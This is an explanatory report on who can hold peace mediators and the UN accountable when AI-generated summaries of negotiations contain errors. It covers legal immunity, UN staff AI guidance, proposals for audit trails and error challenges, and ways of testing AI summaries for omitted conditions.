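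### Who can call a peace mediator to account

The mandate-giver has the most formal power. A UN envoy reports to the Secretary-General and often briefs the Security Council, and the Secretary-General can instruct or replace the envoy. A state's envoy answers to the government that sent them. But the mandate-giver relies mainly on the mediator's own reports. If the mediator has not noticed that a summary was biased, they will blame the rebels for walking out when they report back.

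The parties can complain to the mandate-giver or refuse to meet the mediator. In 2017 the Houthi movement in Yemen announced that it would no longer deal with the UN envoy, Ismail Ould Cheikh Ahmed, whom it accused of bias. He left the post the following year. Refusal is a powerful sanction, but a party can use it against a fair mediator as easily as a careless one, and a party that gained from a mediator's mistake will not use it.

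People who live near the front line have the most to lose and the fewest ways to hold a mediator to account. They did not appoint the mediator, cannot dismiss anyone, and may never learn that an AI summary existed. They mostly depend on the mediator's reputation, since a mediator known for mistakes may not be invited again. But confidentiality hides most of the information that would shape that reputation.

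### Immunity and the responsibility of the UN

People harmed by a UN mediation can rarely hold the UN to account in court. The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations gives the organisation immunity from every form of legal process unless it expressly waives that immunity. UN officials are immune for what they say, write and do in their official capacity, and the most senior have the wider immunity of diplomats. A family whose house the rebels shelled after the walkout could not sue a UN envoy over the summary. The Convention also makes the UN's documents inviolable, so no court could order it to hand over the prompts.

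However, the Secretary-General must waive an official's immunity where it would impede justice and the waiver would not harm the UN's interests. The UN must also provide ways to settle private-law disputes. Haitians who caught cholera after peacekeepers brought it to the country in 2010 relied on this second duty. The UN refused in 2013 to consider their claims, saying this would mean reviewing political and policy matters, and an American appeals court upheld its immunity in 2016. How an envoy conducted peace talks is a more political question than how a camp disposed of its sewage, so a claim about a bad AI summary would probably fail too.

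The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted articles on the responsibility of international organisations in 2011. Lawyers often use them as the starting point, though they are not a treaty. Under the articles, an organisation is responsible if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations.

Attribution would be the easy part, because an organisation is responsible for what its officials and agents do in their official capacity, even if they disobey instructions. The UN would be responsible if an assistant pasted session notes into a chatbot that the UN had forbidden. It also could not blame the model, because a member of staff chose to use the output.

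A breach is much harder to establish, because no rule of international law clearly requires a mediator to summarise accurately. A leak that exposed a witness to reprisals might come closer to a breach, because the UN has human rights duties. Even then, the articles set up no court, and their rules on bringing a claim cover only states and other organisations.

CMI is a private body and does not share the UN's immunity under the Convention. A claimant could in principle sue it, but would face much the same difficulties with confidentiality and proof as the contractor in the hospital case.

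### What the UN asks of its own staff

The UN's most recent rules on AI in peace operations concern pictures and sound. UN Department of Peace Operations' *The Use of AI-Generated Audiovisual Content* (2026) took effect on 1 June 2026 and binds civilian staff, uniformed personnel and outside suppliers. An office that wants to use even a cartoon-style AI image of a sensitive subject, such as violence or displacement, has to submit four things:

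- the risks to human rights and to the UN's reputation
- the reason why an authentic image will not do
- the steps it will take to limit the risks
- the name of the author and of whoever is responsible for changes.

The head of the mission must approve the idea beforehand and clear the finished image, and the office must keep records. The office should not use an image if it is unsure whether viewers could mistake it for a real one. CMI's principles lack most of these elements. The penalty for ignoring the procedure is mild, with only corrective measures or extra training mentioned.

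The procedure excludes AI used for analysis or for writing text. A mission therefore needs its head's approval for an AI drawing of a displaced family, but the procedure sets no requirements for an AI summary of talks on whether displaced families can return home. Staff in the UN's regional political divisions may consult the procedure as a reference, but it does not bind them in the same way.

For text, the main document is the United Nations' *Updated UN Guidance on the Use of AI Tools at Work*, a message to all staff dated 5 March 2025. It made Microsoft's Copilot Chat the only free chatbot that staff may use for work. Staff must check its output very carefully and may not enter strictly confidential material. The guidance also states that users "remain accountable" for the quality, accuracy and appropriateness of the output.

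This is more precise than CMI's "human actors" because it identifies the person who used the tool, but that may be the wrong person to hold accountable. In the ceasefire talks, the user is the analyst, while the envoy who wanted one page by six o'clock never touched the tool. Elish would call this a moral crumple zone, because a junior employee takes the blame for a deadline that someone else set.

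The ban on strictly confidential material should keep the rebels' bottom line out of the chatbot, because the UN reserves that category for information whose disclosure could do exceptionally grave damage. But staff may upload notes marked only "confidential", the lower category, and the office that writes the notes normally chooses the marking. A hurried office could therefore mark its notes too low and summarise them with AI without technically breaking the rule.

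The guidance does not require staff to record how they used the tool, but Copilot chats stay inside the UN's IT environment. An internal investigator may therefore be able to recover some of them, though the rebels could not.

Little above this level is specific to AI. The Secretary-General sets binding rules for UN staff through bulletins, and none of the titles from 2018 to 2024 in the United Nations' *Secretary-General's Bulletins* mentions AI. Principles that the UN system adopted in 2022 call for oversight and audit in general terms. Devex's *UN agencies embrace AI as budgets fall and staff demand rises* reports that guidance has emerged "at varying paces" elsewhere in the system.

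An outside review could change this. The UN Joint Inspection Unit is the only independent external body that oversees the whole UN system. Its *Report of the Joint Inspection Unit for 2025* (2026) lists reviews of digital transformation and data governance among its 13 projects for 2026, but none on AI alone. The UN proper accepted 78% of the recommendations in the unit's reports from 2017 to 2024 and has carried out 88% of those, or about 69% of the total. A recommendation on envoys' use of AI would therefore have a fair chance of taking effect.

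### Proposals that go further

CMI's May 2026 webinar with the Centre for International Law in Singapore produced a more concrete list of requirements than CMI's principles. The Centre concludes that peace organisations need audit trails, clear mandates, training, rules for buying technology, and "mechanisms for affected people to challenge AI-related errors". It does not suggest who would hear a challenge or what remedy they could order.

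Martin Wählisch warns that a human in the loop can become "a false comfort" when people cannot meaningfully question, understand or challenge an AI system's outputs. He used to lead the innovation team in the UN's political department, as the Belfer Center notes, so the warning comes from someone who has promoted these tools.

To question an AI summary, a mediator needs the original notes and someone who reads their language. To understand it, the mediator needs to know what the model was given and what it left out. To challenge it, the mediator needs permission to postpone the meeting. A mediator who has twenty minutes, an English summary and two delegations waiting next door has none of these, but would still satisfy CMI's fourth principle.

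A procedure for challenging errors can be simple. The organisation could give both parties, and local councils near the front line, the name of one person outside the mediation team. If the rebels complained that the mediator had misdescribed their offer, that person would compare the summary with the notes and, without showing them the notes, tell them within a few days whether they were right. If they were, the mediator would correct the point with both sides. Correction is most valuable early on, when it may keep the rebels in the talks, because compensation after a month of shelling would repair very little.

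Atalan and colleagues concentrate on preventing errors. They recommend AI evaluations designed for mediation, training and operating rules for mediators, and secure partnerships between NGOs, international organisations and foreign ministries. They would begin with a narrow pilot of a scenario-simulation tool. This is a sensible start because a mistaken simulation does not attribute to a party something it did not say, although it can still make a mediator too pessimistic about an option.

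An evaluation for mediation would have to test for omissions, since these are the errors that reviewers miss. A team could take notes from old talks, mark 50 conditions that the parties attached to their offers, and count how many survive in the AI summary. Even a perfect result would leave some doubt. If the tool drops a share *p* of conditions, and each one independently, the chance that all 50 survive is

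(1 − *p*)⁵⁰

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 6%, so a tool that kept every condition in the test could still be dropping one in 17. To rule out a rate above 1%, the team would need to test about 300 conditions. Few organisations have that much material ready, so they have good reason to share the work.

IFIT's initiative on AI and conflict resolution, launched in August 2025, puts more of the burden on AI companies. It urges them to improve their system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its model), adjust their training data and build in far more caution. This would help the people with the least protection. The teacher in Darfur has no mandate-giver, analyst or code of conduct, so the caution built into the model may be the only safeguard.

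But the companies have no duty to listen, and nobody in a peace process can dismiss them. IFIT uses public embarrassment as leverage and keeps publishing scores for each model. Average scores rose in IFIT's 2026 retest, but it is impossible to tell whether the publicity caused this, since the models were improving anyway.

### Whether records endanger the talks

The strongest objection to audit trails is that records can get people killed. On 9 September 2025, during negotiations, Israel launched an airstrike at leaders of Hamas's political bureau in Doha. According to the Center for Conflict and Humanitarian Studies, the attack highlighted how vulnerable peace processes are. A log showing who sent a voice message, from where and when would help anyone planning another strike. Leaks can also wreck talks without violence. ICIP, a Catalan peace institute, warns that disinformation can discredit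 mediators and breach the confidentiality in which parties try out ideas, and a genuine leaked offer would be easy to distort. A commander who fears either outcome may stay away from talks.

The objection is weaker against a usage record than against records in general, because most teams already keep something more dangerous. The Yemen team's notes, for example, set out what each representative had argued. A usage record can refer to such notes by number and add almost nothing to the risk:

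| Item | Entry that could endanger someone | Safer entry |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Commander's voice message, sent from the mill at 14:10 | File 12, pages 1 to 9 |
| Output | Full text of the summary | File 13, with a hash to prove that nobody changed it |
| Check | Analyst's name, and what the commander really offered | Sentence 2 not compared with file 12 |
| Use | Told the commander's deputy that the government had offered the road | Sentence 2 used with party B, session 3 |

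The team would store the files and the list of names separately. A thief who took only the usage record would learn that someone had skipped a check, but not who. An investigator with all three could trace the error in minutes.

Records also need to cover drafts that arrive from outside. Kirill Dmitriev, an envoy who negotiates for Russia and is not a mediator, said in November 2026 that AI can draft a diplomatic agreement and then rework it to better reflect Russia's position. Gândul's *Emisarul de pace al lui Putin, Kirill Dmitriev, mizează pe inteligența artificială* adds that he did not say whether this had happened in the talks on Ukraine. CMI's principles do not bind negotiators like him. A mediator who feeds such a draft into another model to find a compromise should at least note who supplied it, or the compromise may start from one side's text without anyone noticing.

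Sealing the archives would partly protect the full files. The 1946 Convention keeps UN archives out of court, and the Secretary-General has issued separate bulletins for the records of particularly sensitive bodies, including the joint mechanism that investigated chemical attacks in Syria. A similar bulletin could cover a peace process. Sealing would not keep out hackers, however, and private organisations such as CMI do not have the Convention's protection.

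Delayed release helps historians more than the parties. Under UN rules, confidential records normally open after 20 years, by which time the mediator has retired and the front line has moved or become a border. Old records would still be useful for testing AI tools. Dialogue Action's *Peacebuilding & AI* (2025), based on consultations with mediators and technology companies, proposes an AI tool that draws on past mediations, but its developers would need records that cautious mediators prefer not to keep.

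Internal review is the most useful of the three because it can happen during the talks. A reviewer with clearance could read ten randomly chosen usage records a month and check them against the notes. However, the reviewer lacks independence because they work for the organisation whose mediator may have made the mistake. A small organisation could exchange reviewers with another under a confidentiality agreement, which would fit CMI's commitment to share lessons from its practice.

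Some parties will refuse any record, however carefully the team codes it. The mediator can respect that by keeping AI away from what those parties say and relying on a notetaker or memory, as mediators did before AI.
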